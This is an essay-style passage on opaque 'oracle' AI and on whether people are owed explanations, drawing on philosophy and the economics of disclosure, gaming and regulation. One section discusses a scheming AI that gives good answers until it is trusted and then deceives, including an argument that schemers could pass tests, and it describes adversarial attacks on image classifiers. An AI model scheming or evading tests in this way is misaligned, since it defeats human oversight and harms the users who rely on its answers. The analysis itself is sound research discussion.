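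In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right in most of its forms. They consider a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on the idea that public power needs publicly acceptable reasons, and a right to an account of the whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some alternative at securing the same goods. They also think it is unjustified to demand more of automated decisions than of comparable policies based on social or natural science. Vredenburgh's version of the right applies equally to human bureaucracies, so it largely avoids this last objection.

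Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Even a small share, however, can be a large number of people. A lender that decides a million applications with a 5 per cent error rate makes 50,000 wrong decisions. If an explanation were the only way to expose 1 in 100 of those, 500 people would have no other remedy. Few would call the right to appeal a criminal conviction superfluous because it helps only a minority of the people who have it.

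### Answers first, explanations later

Society may also lose something when it relies on answers that nobody can explain. Zittrain calls this loss "intellectual debt". People incur it when they discover what works before they know why, as they did with aspirin, and it remains until they find the explanation. According to its leaflet, the wakefulness drug modafinil still has no known mechanism. The debt can be well worth taking on, and Zittrain thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked.

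The debts become more dangerous as they accumulate, because systems interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that the cheapest copy of a book about fly genetics on Amazon cost more than 1.7 million dollars. One seller set its price at 99.83 per cent of a rival's, while the rival set its price at 127.059 per cent of the first seller's. Each policy was sensible alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 (0.9983 × 1.27059) in every round. At that rate a 100-dollar book passes a million dollars after 39 rounds.

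Eisen could work out what had happened because both rules were simple. Nobody could do this with opaque systems, and testing every combination of them soon becomes impossible. Ten systems can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. Zittrain compares the problem to bad drug interactions, which are often discovered only after the drugs reach the market.

Zittrain also fears that fewer people will look for explanations. Companies own much of the data that machine learning needs and may be content with answers that have no theory behind them, and funders may come to prefer such answers too. He proposes a public record, like a balance sheet, of where society depends on unexplained answers. Academics would be able to examine hidden data and algorithms once enough people rely on them. A model that invents pizza toppings could stay unexplained indefinitely, but explaining one that gives medical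 advice should be a high research priority.

Understanding why an answer works can help researchers solve other problems, as an example from physics shows. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe programs that design quantum experiments no human physicist had managed to find. The designs worked, but Krenn's group usually needed weeks to understand one. In 2021 the group introduced Theseus, an algorithm that represents its designs as simplified graphs, which physicists can usually understand at once. One design solved a problem about entangling qubits, the simplest quantum systems. Because the researchers could see why it worked, they could extend it to more complex systems.

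### Correct proofs that people cannot survey

In mathematics, an answer can come with a complete proof and still be hard to understand. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, and it can handle proofs far too long for people to follow. Someone reading a ten-million-line proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would need almost a year to finish it and might still not understand the idea behind it.

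Such a proof is still more than an oracle's answer, which would be only "true" and would leave mathematicians to rely on the oracle's record. Anyone can check the proof by computer, no matter who or what wrote it. For most readers, though, the proof only rules out error, whereas an informative reason would also help them solve the next problem.

Mathematicians can accept such a proof before they understand it. If it is correct, they know which statement to explain and have material to work from. In other cases, an explanation may never come. Zittrain mentions the philosopher David Weinberger's suggestion that parts of nature may be predictable with enough computing power yet have no simple theory behind them. If loan default is like that, a lender that waited for a theory would wait forever. The value of understanding is a reason to fund research into successful oracles and to keep the records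 that research needs, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a particular loan or treatment today.

### A good record from a deceptive system

The errors considered so far have been unintentional. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom limited their AI to answering questions because its goals might be flawed, but its answers still affect the world when people act on them. A system with aims of its own could answer correctly until people trusted it, then give a false answer that served those aims.

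Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an AI that tells a user to buy a certain stock. The user might believe it because its earlier tips were good, or because it cited facts about the company's business. They argue that this distinction matters most when the AI may be scheming, since a schemer would also produce a run of good tips. Induction relies on the future resembling the past, and a schemer can exploit that.

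Testing may not help to rule out a schemer. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of being a schemer that would recognise and pass any test, and is otherwise an honest system with a 50 per cent chance of passing. If it passes, the chance that it is a schemer rises to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2 per cent, because the test excludes half of the honest systems but no schemers. If the test is so hard that only a tenth of honest systems would pass, the figure is about 9 per cent. Passing a harder test is better evidence of ability, but under these assumptions it also raises the probability that the system is a schemer.

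The calculation depends on the schemer recognising the test. If testers can disguise tests as ordinary work, a schemer has to behave well in ordinary work too or risk exposure. The argument also applies mainly to general-purpose systems with a lot of information about their situation, since a program that only scores loan applications has no obvious means of forming a plan.

A simple system can still be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no change, and Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also made a plastic turtle that it classified as a rifle from every angle. Zittrain notes that similar tricks work on programs that judge whether skin lesions are malignant, and that insurance payments could give someone a motive to use them. A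 good record on ordinary images does not protect against these attacks, because ordinary use never produces such inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so any account of a system based only on its behaviour must leave some inputs out or group different ones together.

Asking a suspect system for its reasons is a weak remedy, because a system that would lie about the answer could also lie about the reasons. Reasons help only if someone can check them without trusting the system. An investor can, for example, check them against the company's accounts. Researchers may be able to examine the computation inside the model, the approach Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour.

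However, safety doesn't require understanding where a conclusive check exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi group zero-knowledge proofs with oracles because neither offers any insight, but the proofs require less trust. A dishonest party has almost no chance of producing a convincing zero-knowledge proof of a false statement, and a schemer could not get a false theorem past a sound proof checker. People could therefore accept a checked proof from a system that they would not trust with a medical diagnosis. No equivalent check exists for whether a stranger will repay a loan, and in such cases people can either rely on the record or look for reasons.

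### The answer as one piece of evidence

One compromise is to let people use an oracle's answers without setting aside everything else they know. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) contrasts this with preemptionism, the view that a reliable authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. The case for preemptionism rests on track records. If the system is right more often than a loan officer, mixing her judgement with its answer seems likely to make the result worse.

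Suppose the model is right 95 per cent of the time and the officer 80 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the model is right in 19 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.20), and only the officer is right in 4 per cent (0.05 × 0.80). So when they disagree, the model is right 19 times out of 23, or about 83 per cent of the time. The disagreement should lower her confidence in the model's decision, but not enough for her to overrule it.

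New evidence can change that. When the model approves a loan, the officer may have just heard that the applicant's employer is closing, which the model's data may not include. The odds in the model's favour were 19 to 4, so evidence at least five times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right would make the model more likely wrong than right. Under preemptionism, she would set this evidence aside. Lange would have her weigh it and treat the system's output as a "contributory" reason.

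The resulting rule is that users should defer to a proven system unless the question lies outside the area in which people have validated it, the system shows signs of bias or repeated error, an equally reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not account for. Lange thinks this would also keep experts in practice, because they would have to stay alert for exceptions.

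In most cases, then, the user still does what the oracle recommends. The rule also works less well when the user knows less about the system. An officer who has a list of the model's inputs can see that the model lacks last week's news. If she doesn't know the inputs, she may ignore important evidence or count the same fact twice. Lange accepts that few current systems meet the conditions for deference, though some narrow medical imaging programs come close.

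### Reasons from the institution

Another compromise places the duty to give reasons on the institution rather than the system. Buijsman argues that someone must be able to explain the final decision, and that opaque AI is acceptable if its role leaves this possible. One experimental system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of reporting whether a patient has the condition. The doctor then decides from test results that she understands and can cite. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and a patient went for further tests if either raised a concern.

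A health insurer provides the closest parallel to lending. Its system automatically pays claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI. Every rejection therefore comes from a person who can give reasons for it. Claimants whom the system pays have little need for an explanation.

The lender could copy this. Its model would accept 80 of 100 applicants, of whom 2 default, and a loan officer would decide the other 20. If she is right about 80 per cent of them, she makes 4 errors, and the total is 6 instead of the oracle's 5. She refuses about 14 people and can give each of them a real reason. To match the oracle's accuracy, she must be right about at least 85 per cent of the cases that the model would have refused. Otherwise the arrangement produces extra mistakes, which harm the lender and some of its applicants.

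A lender could instead keep the oracle's refusals and attach a justification to each. This is called algorithmic justifiability, which means that people can understand why a decision is correct, whether or not the system reached it on those grounds. A second program or an employee might write the justification. Suppose the model relied partly on an applicant's postcode because it correlates with debt. Learning this would not tell her whether the refusal was right, but a statement that her monthly debts exceed her monthly income would, and she and the loan officer could both check it. Appeal courts generally review a judge's stated reasons in a similar way, by asking whether they support the decision rather than whether they led the judge to it.

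A program that can justify correct decisions may also write persuasive justifications for wrong ones, so this arrangement helps only if reviewers can tell the difference, which again depends on d and f. Justifications can also hide unequal treatment. A lender might refuse some applicants because their debts exceed 40 per cent of income, but lend to others whose debts are 50 per cent. Each refusal letter would look reasonable to its recipient. The inconsistency would show only if the lender kept its reasons on file and let an auditor compare them with the loans it had granted.

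## The view that competition favours oracles unless rules intervene

Keeping reasons on file costs a lender money, so even someone convinced that accurate decisions need reasons may doubt that firms will supply them. On this view, oracles spread because they are more profitable to build and sell, whatever their merits, and only a rule can change that.

Tran (2026) argues broadly in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that AI companies race to be first and to grow quickly, and that they treat transparency as friction. Tran's example is Tesla, which relies on opaque neural networks to drive its cars instead of separate modules or explicit rules, despite repeated controversies over safety. The example doesn't show that competition caused this choice, because Tesla may simply believe that the opaque design drives better. Assessing the claim requires looking at what a firm gains and loses by giving reasons.

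### One firm's choice

Suppose a company sells credit models to lenders and charges a fee for each application. It could build its model to give informative reasons. Let s be the extra amount that lenders would pay for the reasons, L the revenue the company would lose because the model would be less accurate, and k the cost of producing and disclosing the reasons. The company gains by supplying reasons only if:

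s > L + k

Other people benefit from the reasons too. Applicants can correct mistakes and plan, and citizens can check how lenders use their power. Let x be the value of the reasons to everyone except the company and its buyers, minus any harm that the extra errors do to them. Society gains if:

s + x > L + k

When L + k lies between s and s + x, the company will withhold reasons that are worth having.

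In an invented example, lenders would pay a company 2 dollars per application for reasons. Supplying the reasons would lower accuracy, which would reduce the company's revenue by 3 dollars, and producing and disclosing them would cost another 2 dollars. The company would lose 3 dollars per application (2 − 3 − 2), so it sells an oracle. If the reasons are worth 6 dollars to other people, society would have gained 3 dollars per application from having them (2 + 6 − 3 − 2).

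If the reasons were worth only 2 dollars to other people, society would lose a dollar by having them, and the oracle would be the better product. The size of L is also in dispute. If giving reasons did not reduce accuracy, the company in this example would break even on them.

### Two firms

Competition can make the problem worse. Suppose that companies A and B handle the same number of applications and each earn 10 dollars per application by selling oracles. As before, a company that gives reasons loses 3 dollars and creates 6 dollars of benefit for others, but now 4 of those 6 dollars go to its rival and 2 go to applicants. The rival could benefit because both models use the same credit files. If an applicant learns from A's model that her file lists a payment as missed when she made it, and she has the file corrected, B's model gets better data too.

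The table shows what each company earns per application. These figures are also invented.

| | B gives reasons | B sells an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| A gives reasons | A earns 11, B earns 11 | A earns 7, B earns 14 |
| A sells an oracle | A earns 14, B earns 7 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

A earns 3 dollars more by selling an oracle, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore sell oracles and earn 10 dollars each, although each would earn 11 if both gave reasons, and applicants would also be better off. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

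The dilemma arises only if the benefit to the rival is larger than the 3 dollars that giving reasons costs. If all 6 dollars went to applicants, each company would earn 10 dollars when both sold oracles and 7 when both gave reasons, so neither would want to change. In the table, both companies could earn more by agreeing on and enforcing an industry standard that requires reasons. If only applicants benefit, the companies have no motive to agree, so someone else must compel or pay them to give reasons.

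A penalty of more than 3 dollars per application for selling an oracle would make giving reasons the better choice in either case. But it would do so even if the reasons were worth less than they cost, so a regulator needs some estimate of x before setting the penalty.

Competition also affects s and L directly. A lender with only one possible supplier might pay slightly less for a slightly less accurate model. If a rival sells a more accurate one at the same price, the lender can switch, and the company loses the whole sale. The rival gains that revenue, so the company's L can be much larger than society's loss from the extra errors. But a lender that cares about reasons can switch to get them, which makes s larger too. Competition gives more weight to whatever buyers notice and care about. It favours oracles only if buyers care more about small differences in accuracy than about reasons,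 or can judge accuracy more easily.

### Why buyers may pay little for reasons

Buyers may care little about reasons because the decisions are usually about someone else. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, note that the buyer of an AI system, its user and the person it harms are often different. Washington, D.C. chose the model that rated its teachers, and the teachers who lost their jobs had no say in the choice.

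Applicants could in principle choose a lender that explains its refusals, but they are likely to compare interest rates and think about refusal letters only after getting one. If a lender accepts 80 of 100 applicants, its revenue comes from those 80, while the other 20 have the most use for reasons. The lender itself still has some use for reasons, for tasks such as finding faults in the model and handling complaints, so s is not zero.

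Reasons are also hard to judge. Economists call something a credence good if buyers find its quality hard to judge even after using it. Car repairs are a standard example, because a driver whose car now works may never know whether it needed the new part. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Biermann and others in which people treated algorithmic advice as a credence good even after using it repeatedly.

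An explanation has the same problem. If Steve, the refused applicant, raises his income as advised and the lender still refuses him, he cannot tell whether the explanation was false or something else in his file changed. The lender bought the explanation from a software company and may not know either. A separate program can invent a fluent explanation that looks just like one listing the factors the model used.

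In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how this kind of uncertainty can drive good products out of a market. Suppose a faithful explanation is worth 6 dollars to a lender and an invented one is worth nothing. If lenders can't tell them apart and believe a third are faithful, they will pay at most 2 dollars for either kind. A company that spends 5 dollars to produce each faithful explanation will stop offering them. Invented explanations will remain profitable for a while because they cost almost nothing and require no change to the model. Once lenders realise only invented explanations are left, they will stop paying for them.

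Before that point, a market could offer plenty of explanations but very few informative reasons, so counting the products with an explanation feature is a poor way to test whether competition favours oracles.

Truthful certificates of quality may not solve the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' model, two firms each choose whether to sell a reliable AI system or a less reliable one. The reliable system is slower and costs more, and its maker can buy a certificate, but only some users understand it. If too few do, both firms sell the less reliable system, even in some cases where society would be better off with one firm selling each kind. Users who don't understand the certificate would benefit from the reliable system but won't pay extra for it.

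The model is about hidden errors, so it applies to reasons only by analogy. Reasons may be even harder to sell, because a lender eventually learns from a default that it was wrong to approve a loan, while nothing comparable exposes a false explanation. But a large bank can employ statisticians to check explanations against the AI system's behaviour, so the problem should be worst where the buyers are individuals or small organisations.

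### Lawsuits and copying

Disclosing an explanation can be expensive even if writing it is cheap. A refused applicant who learns that her postcode counted against her may be able to bring a discrimination claim that she could not have brought otherwise. If 1 in 1,000 refused applicants sued and each case cost the lender 5,000 dollars, the average cost would be 5 dollars per refusal. With one refusal in every five applications, that adds a dollar per application to k.

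This dollar is a cost to the lender, but much of it may not be a cost to society. If the lender did discriminate, the lawsuit compensates the person the lender wronged and gives other lenders a reason to behave better. A firm that counts its legal exposure as a cost of disclosure may therefore be avoiding the accountability that makes reasons valuable to other people.

Disclosure also makes copying easier. Suppose a credit score is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a constant. A rival that knows the inputs and exact scores of 11 sufficiently different applicants can solve 11 equations for the 11 unknown numbers and reproduce the model. Each yes-or-no answer reveals much less than an exact score, so the rival would need many more. A neural network is harder to copy exactly, but a rival can still use its answers and explanations as training data. Copying gives other lenders a good model at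 little cost, though firms may invest less in models that anyone can copy.

Tran notes that freely available language models lag 5 to 12 months behind proprietary ones in benchmark scores, and takes this as a sign of how valuable restricted access is. The lag could equally be due to the larger budgets of the companies that keep their models private.

### Gaming

Applicants can use what they learn as well. Someone who knows that a lender favours small debts can pay hers off, which makes her a better risk. But if she learns that it favours people who make many phone calls, she can make more calls without becoming more likely to repay. Making those calls is gaming, which means changing one's data to get a better decision without changing what the decision is meant to measure. Gaming makes decisions less accurate, so it harms society as well as the lender.

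Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this effect in a field experiment in Kenya, where lenders use phone data to decide on small loans. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use and paid them weekly rewards. One challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, if the app guessed from a participant's phone use that she had a high income. Other challenges had different targets, such as using the phone like an intelligent person. Some participants, chosen at random, learned only the target and the reward. Others also saw the app's formula and a calculator showing how much each change in behaviour would earn them.

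Standard rules assume that people won't change their behaviour. Disclosure increased the typical error of these rules by 23 per cent, from 3.78 to 4.64 dollars. The error is the gap between the reward the rule paid and the reward the person should have received given their actual characteristics.

Björkegren and colleagues also built rules that account for gaming. They assume that changing a behaviour by an amount m costs a person ½cm², where c is higher for behaviours that are harder to change. If the rule pays β for each unit of the behaviour, the person gains βm − ½cm² from the change. This gain is largest when m = β/c, so people change a behaviour more when it pays more and when it is easier to change.

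The errors arise because people change their behaviour by different amounts. The rule could subtract the change if it were the same for everyone, but someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change her behaviour as someone at the 10th.

To estimate how hard each behaviour is to change, the experimenters paid people randomly chosen amounts to change particular behaviours. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. The new rules put less weight on behaviours that are easy to change. In the rule for income, for example, each text sent lowered the reward by 0.107 cents instead of 0.395 cents. When the new rules were fully disclosed, the typical error was 4.13 dollars, 9.3 per cent higher than when the standard rules were kept secret.

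Both estimates are imprecise. Given their standard errors, the loss from disclosure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent for the standard rules and from about 1 to 18 per cent for the new ones. Participants also learned far more than a refusal letter would tell them, since they saw the entire formula and could try out changes on the calculator. A single reason such as "your debts are too high" gives less help to anyone trying to game the system. But borrowers with months to prepare and a larger loan at stake might try harder than participants did for 10 dollars a week.

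Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming either, because borrowers experiment and share what they learn. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that several lenders restricted lending after borrowers manipulated their systems. A lender that judges applicants by their debts and income needs secrecy less than one that judges them by their phone habits, because an applicant who reduces debt or earns more usually does become a better risk. How much disclosure harms a lender therefore depends partly on which data it chose to use.

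### When full secrecy does not pay

A firm can sometimes do better by disclosing part of its rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study a system that publishes several possible rules and privately uses one of them. They assume that applicants are cautious, meaning that an applicant changes her data only if the change would get her accepted under every published rule and costs less than acceptance is worth to her.

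Their example is an employer that announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who are good at both can be confident of passing. A candidate who is good at only one must study the other to be sure, and may decide this is too much work. If the employer had named the topic, she could have prepared for that alone.

Full secrecy would also discourage gaming, but it would prevent useful changes too. Some well-qualified applicants look unqualified on paper, and if they know roughly what the firm wants, they can change their data and get the acceptance they deserve. The firm does best when it publishes rules that most qualified applicants can meet but that are too difficult for most unqualified ones.

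Hikri and Rosenfeld first tested this on artificial data designed to show the effect. A system that disclosed its exact rule decided 88.4 per cent of cases correctly, and one that published three possible rules decided 99.2 per cent correctly. They then used employment records from Alabama, with simulated applicants. Accuracy rose as they allowed the system more ambiguity, but levelled off before it reached the limit, and the system did not use all the ambiguity it was allowed.

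These results weaken the claim that firms always gain from more secrecy, but they don't show that firms gain from giving informative reasons. The applicants were simulated, and the best policy was controlled vagueness, under which some people may work to satisfy rules the firm never applies. Hikri and Rosenfeld leave open whether competition for users would make firms more ambiguous or more transparent.

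### Silence as bad news

The strongest argument against the whole view is that firms with good reasons will disclose them voluntarily, and buyers will think badly of firms that don't. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

Suppose credit models are worth between 0 and 10 dollars per application to a lender, depending on how sound their grounds are, with the values spread evenly over that range. Each company knows its own model's value and can prove it at no cost. If all the companies stay silent, lenders will pay the average of 5 dollars for any model. Every company whose model is worth more than 5 dollars then does better by disclosing its value. The remaining models are worth 2.50 dollars on average, so lenders will pay only that for them, and companies whose models are worth more than 2.50 dollars disclose too. This continues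 until only the companies with the worst models have nothing to gain by disclosing. No rule is needed to make companies disclose, because lenders assume the worst about any company that stays silent.

The result changes when disclosure is expensive. Suppose companies whose models are worth less than t stay silent. Lenders then pay t/2 for a silent company's model. A company whose model is worth t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent if t minus the cost of disclosure equals t/2, so t is twice the cost. If disclosure costs 2 dollars, companies whose models are worth less than 4 dollars stay silent, which is 40 per cent of them. If giving reasons also costs 3 dollars in lost accuracy, the total cost is 5 dollars, t rises to 10, and no company gains by disclosing. Grossman and Milgrom's argument is therefore most convincing for companies that already have good reasons and need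 only publish them.

It also assumes that companies know the grounds of their models' decisions and can prove them. A company that sells a large neural network may have no informative reasons to disclose. Its silence is then a sign that it doesn't know the grounds, rather than that it knows they are bad. If all its rivals use similar networks, silence doesn't help lenders choose among the companies.

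People may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld. This suggests that senders stayed silent because they correctly expected receivers not to be suspicious enough.

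The result probably applies better to applicants than to professional buyers. A bank that buys models every year can learn which silent suppliers sold it disappointing models, but a person who applies for a few loans in her life gets little feedback and may never find out whether a refusal was a mistake.

Later theory also gives less reason to expect full disclosure. Zhang and colleagues cite a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which some customers do not understand what firms disclose. Voluntary disclosure may then fail, and mandatory disclosure can make people better off. They also cite work by Board showing that competition can weaken the incentive to disclose. For example, if disclosure would reveal that two products are nearly the same, the sellers may prefer to keep buyers uncertain and avoid a price war.

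### What AI developers disclose

OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in September 2024, when it released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI decided to hide the raw reasoning and show users a model-written summary. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, listed competitive advantage among the factors it had weighed. An obvious concern is that a rival could train its own model on the raw text.

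The other factors were user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating its user. OpenAI thought monitoring would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it didn't want to show users the unpolished text. The decision is therefore evidence that competition discourages disclosure, but OpenAI might have hidden the reasoning even without rivals.

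Hiding the raw reasoning did not make o1 an oracle, because its answers can still contain reasons. A user who asks for a proof, for example, gets steps she can check. The raw reasoning might also have misled her, since a model's written reasoning does not reliably describe how it reached its output. But it can help a user find the step where an answer went wrong, and a summary may omit that step.

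Full disclosure of a model's reasoning did not become the norm after one company adopted it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that shows its reasoning in full. The following month OpenAI began giving users more detailed summaries, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument would lead one to expect. But in May 2025 Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model with summaries. That same month Anthropic, which had shown the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, started condensing the longest reasoning of its new Claude 4 models.

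A wider measure of disclosure also fell in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data, computing power and safety tests. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points and the French company Mistral's fell by 37.

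Part of the change in scores comes from changes in the index itself. The 2024 scores rose largely because companies began to submit reports containing previously unpublished information. In 2025 the index covered some new companies and used new indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the researchers also raised the standard for several indicators. But some companies did become more secretive. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

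The differences between companies are harder to reconcile with the idea that competition forces everyone towards secrecy. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much each company prioritises transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than the rest. This may be because business customers are better able to judge disclosures and demand them, although other differences between the companies could also explain it.

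Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one. In terms of the inequality, this would mean that the benefits to these companies outweigh the drawbacks only when they disclose a little.

The index measures what companies disclose about how they build and release their models, not whether the models give reasons for particular decisions. A company could publish its training data and safety tests and still sell an oracle. The index is therefore better evidence of how willing companies generally are to disclose information than of how often they sell oracles.

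### Agents and answer-only AI

Writers on AI safety make a similar-sounding claim that markets will prefer agents to answer-only AI. An agent acts on its own, for example by sending emails or placing orders, while an answer-only AI leaves every action to people. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would win because they do more, and do it better and faster. If he is right, an agreement not to build agents would be hard to maintain, because anyone who broke it would gain an advantage.

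Steve's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* argues that this is backwards. However safe a design is, someone will always be able to gain by building a more powerful and less safe one, so people must agree to stop somewhere. Answer-only AI is a good place to stop because the rule is simple: the system may only display output on a screen. An outside inspector might be able to check that, whereas a rule permitting only "low-impact" agents would lead to endless disputes. Steve also thinks a rogue employee would find it harder to turn an answer-only AI into a dangerous agent than to remove the restraints from an existing agent. Steve offers these arguments with low confidence, and added a note in 2022 calling the essay old and partly mistaken.

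A commenter on the essay replies that people are sometimes a handicap. In high-frequency trading, a firm that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. Development has since moved in the direction Branwen predicted, and Wan and colleagues describe a greater emphasis on agents by 2025.

The market for agents could grow without making oracles more common, since what a system is allowed to do is separate from how much it explains. The two are connected mainly through speed. If a system acts before anyone could read its reasons, the reasons cannot prevent a mistake, and a buyer may pay less for them. They can still help someone correct the mistake or claim compensation afterwards, but that person is often not the buyer.

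## The view that requiring explanations can do harm

If competition leads firms to withhold reasons worth having, a law could require firms to give them. But several economists have built models in which such a law can leave customers worse off. Firms may respond by changing their prices, product quality or safety spending, and customers can lose more from those changes than they gain from the explanations.

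### Why a firm would hold back a free explanation

*Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that sell a product built on AI, such as car insurance with prices set by an algorithm. A policymaker decides how much the firms must explain and aims to maximise consumer surplus, which is what the product is worth to customers minus what they pay for it.

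Mohammadi's doctoral dissertation, *Human-AI Interaction in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), contains a longer version of the model. Without regulation, the game has three stages. The firms first choose how deeply to explain their decisions, then the quality of their products, and finally their prices. The stages follow this order because prices are the easiest for a firm to change and a strategy for explanations is the hardest. At each stage the firms choose simultaneously, knowing all the earlier choices.

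Customers can see all three features before they buy. A product's value to a customer, after she has paid for it, is:

V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)x

V is what any product of this kind is worth to her, q is quality, p is price and ξ is the depth of explanation, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Customers differ in how much they care about quality (θ) and in how badly an incomplete explanation serves them (x). Both are spread evenly across customers between 0 and 1. t measures how much explanations matter overall.

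A firm pays βq² for quality q, so doubling quality quadruples the cost. Explanations cost nothing and don't reduce accuracy, so L and k in the earlier inequality are both zero. Both firms would seem to have reason to explain everything.

An invented example shows why they might not. One firm's product has a quality of 90 and the other's 60, and t is 12. The table lists the figure for the firm with the better product first, and profits are in dollars per customer in the whole market.

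| | Prices | Market shares | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality costs 4.50 and 2, both explain fully | 20 and 10 | 67% and 33% | 8.83 and 1.33 |
| Quality costs 9 and 4, both explain fully | 20 and 10 | 67% and 33% | 4.33 and −0.67 |
| Quality costs 9 and 4, better firm explains half | 19 and 11 | 63% and 37% | 3.03 and 0.03 |

When quality is cheap, both firms make money and explain fully. When the cost of quality doubles, the weaker firm loses 67 cents per customer. In Mohammadi's account, it would raise its quality to match its rival's, and the two firms would undercut each other until neither made a profit. The better firm can prevent this by explaining less. Some customers who mind the missing explanation move to the weaker firm, which can then break even without improving its product. The better firm gives up $1.30 of profit to avoid a price war.

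In this outcome, the products are the same as before, but the average customer is 1.60 dollars worse off than if both firms explained fully. In some cases in the model, therefore, firms prefer partial explanations, customers prefer full ones, and a policymaker has a reason to step in.

The better firm's motive depends on how its rival would respond to full explanations. If the weaker firm would leave the market rather than improve its product, the better firm could explain everything and then charge a monopoly price. Mohammadi accepts that requiring full explanations could lead to a monopoly when quality is expensive. Customers would then get complete explanations but have only one seller.

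The model also bears on the worry that explanations help rivals copy a product. As quality becomes more expensive, Mohammadi expects the larger firm to explain less and the smaller firm's quality to fall. Both declines occur in the model without any copying, though someone who saw them together might conclude that the smaller firm had been learning from the larger one's explanations.

### How full explanations can cost customers money

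Customers can also be better off with less explanation, because a full explanation makes a mediocre product easier to sell. Suppose two firms compete, and a customer values the weaker firm's cheaper product at 12 dollars with a full explanation and 9 dollars with a partial one. At a price of 10 dollars, she buys it only if the explanation is full. If neither firm explains fully, the weaker firm has to cut its price or improve its product to keep her.

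In the first row of the table, the average customer gets quality worth 43.33 dollars and pays 16.67, leaving a surplus of about 26.67 (ignoring V, which is the same for everyone). Now suppose both firms explain only half, and this pushes both to a quality of 90. Their products are then identical, and competition drives the price towards zero because the model includes no cost of serving an extra customer. The average customer gets quality worth 45 dollars and loses 3 dollars from the missing explanation, so her surplus is 42 dollars. She gains about 15 dollars, nearly all from the lower price.

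That gain probably would not last. At a price near zero, neither firm would recover the $4.50 it spends on quality, and firms that foresaw this might not enter the market.

The gain from less explanation also depends on whether the policymaker counts firms' profits as well as consumer surplus. If both count, prices cancel out, because customers pay what firms receive. Total welfare is then the value of the products minus the cost of making them, which is 36.83 dollars per customer with full explanations (43.33 − 6.50) and 33 dollars with half explanations (42 − 9). Full explanations therefore give higher total welfare, although half explanations give higher consumer surplus.

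The published version has the policymaker maximise consumer surplus. In an early version with nearly the same title, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) had the policymaker maximise total welfare and assumed that every customer buys from one of the two firms. They found that a mandate often makes society better off, but that requiring full explanations can sometimes make both firms and customers worse off.

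Neither version argues for leaving every market unregulated. The later work compares three kinds of rule: a single depth of explanation for both firms, a standard that each firm can adopt or ignore, and a minimum that firms can exceed. The last two let firms offer different depths of explanation, and Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that such flexible rules do better than either a full mandate or no regulation. To choose the right standard, though, a regulator would need to know how much quality costs and how much customers value explanations.

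Mohammadi acknowledges that partial explanations may also serve some groups systematically worse than others. A lender might explain how credit history affected its decisions but not how employment did. If employment matters most in decisions about a disadvantaged group, its members will usually get less useful explanations. In the model, only full explanations serve everyone equally well.

### Audits instead of simple models

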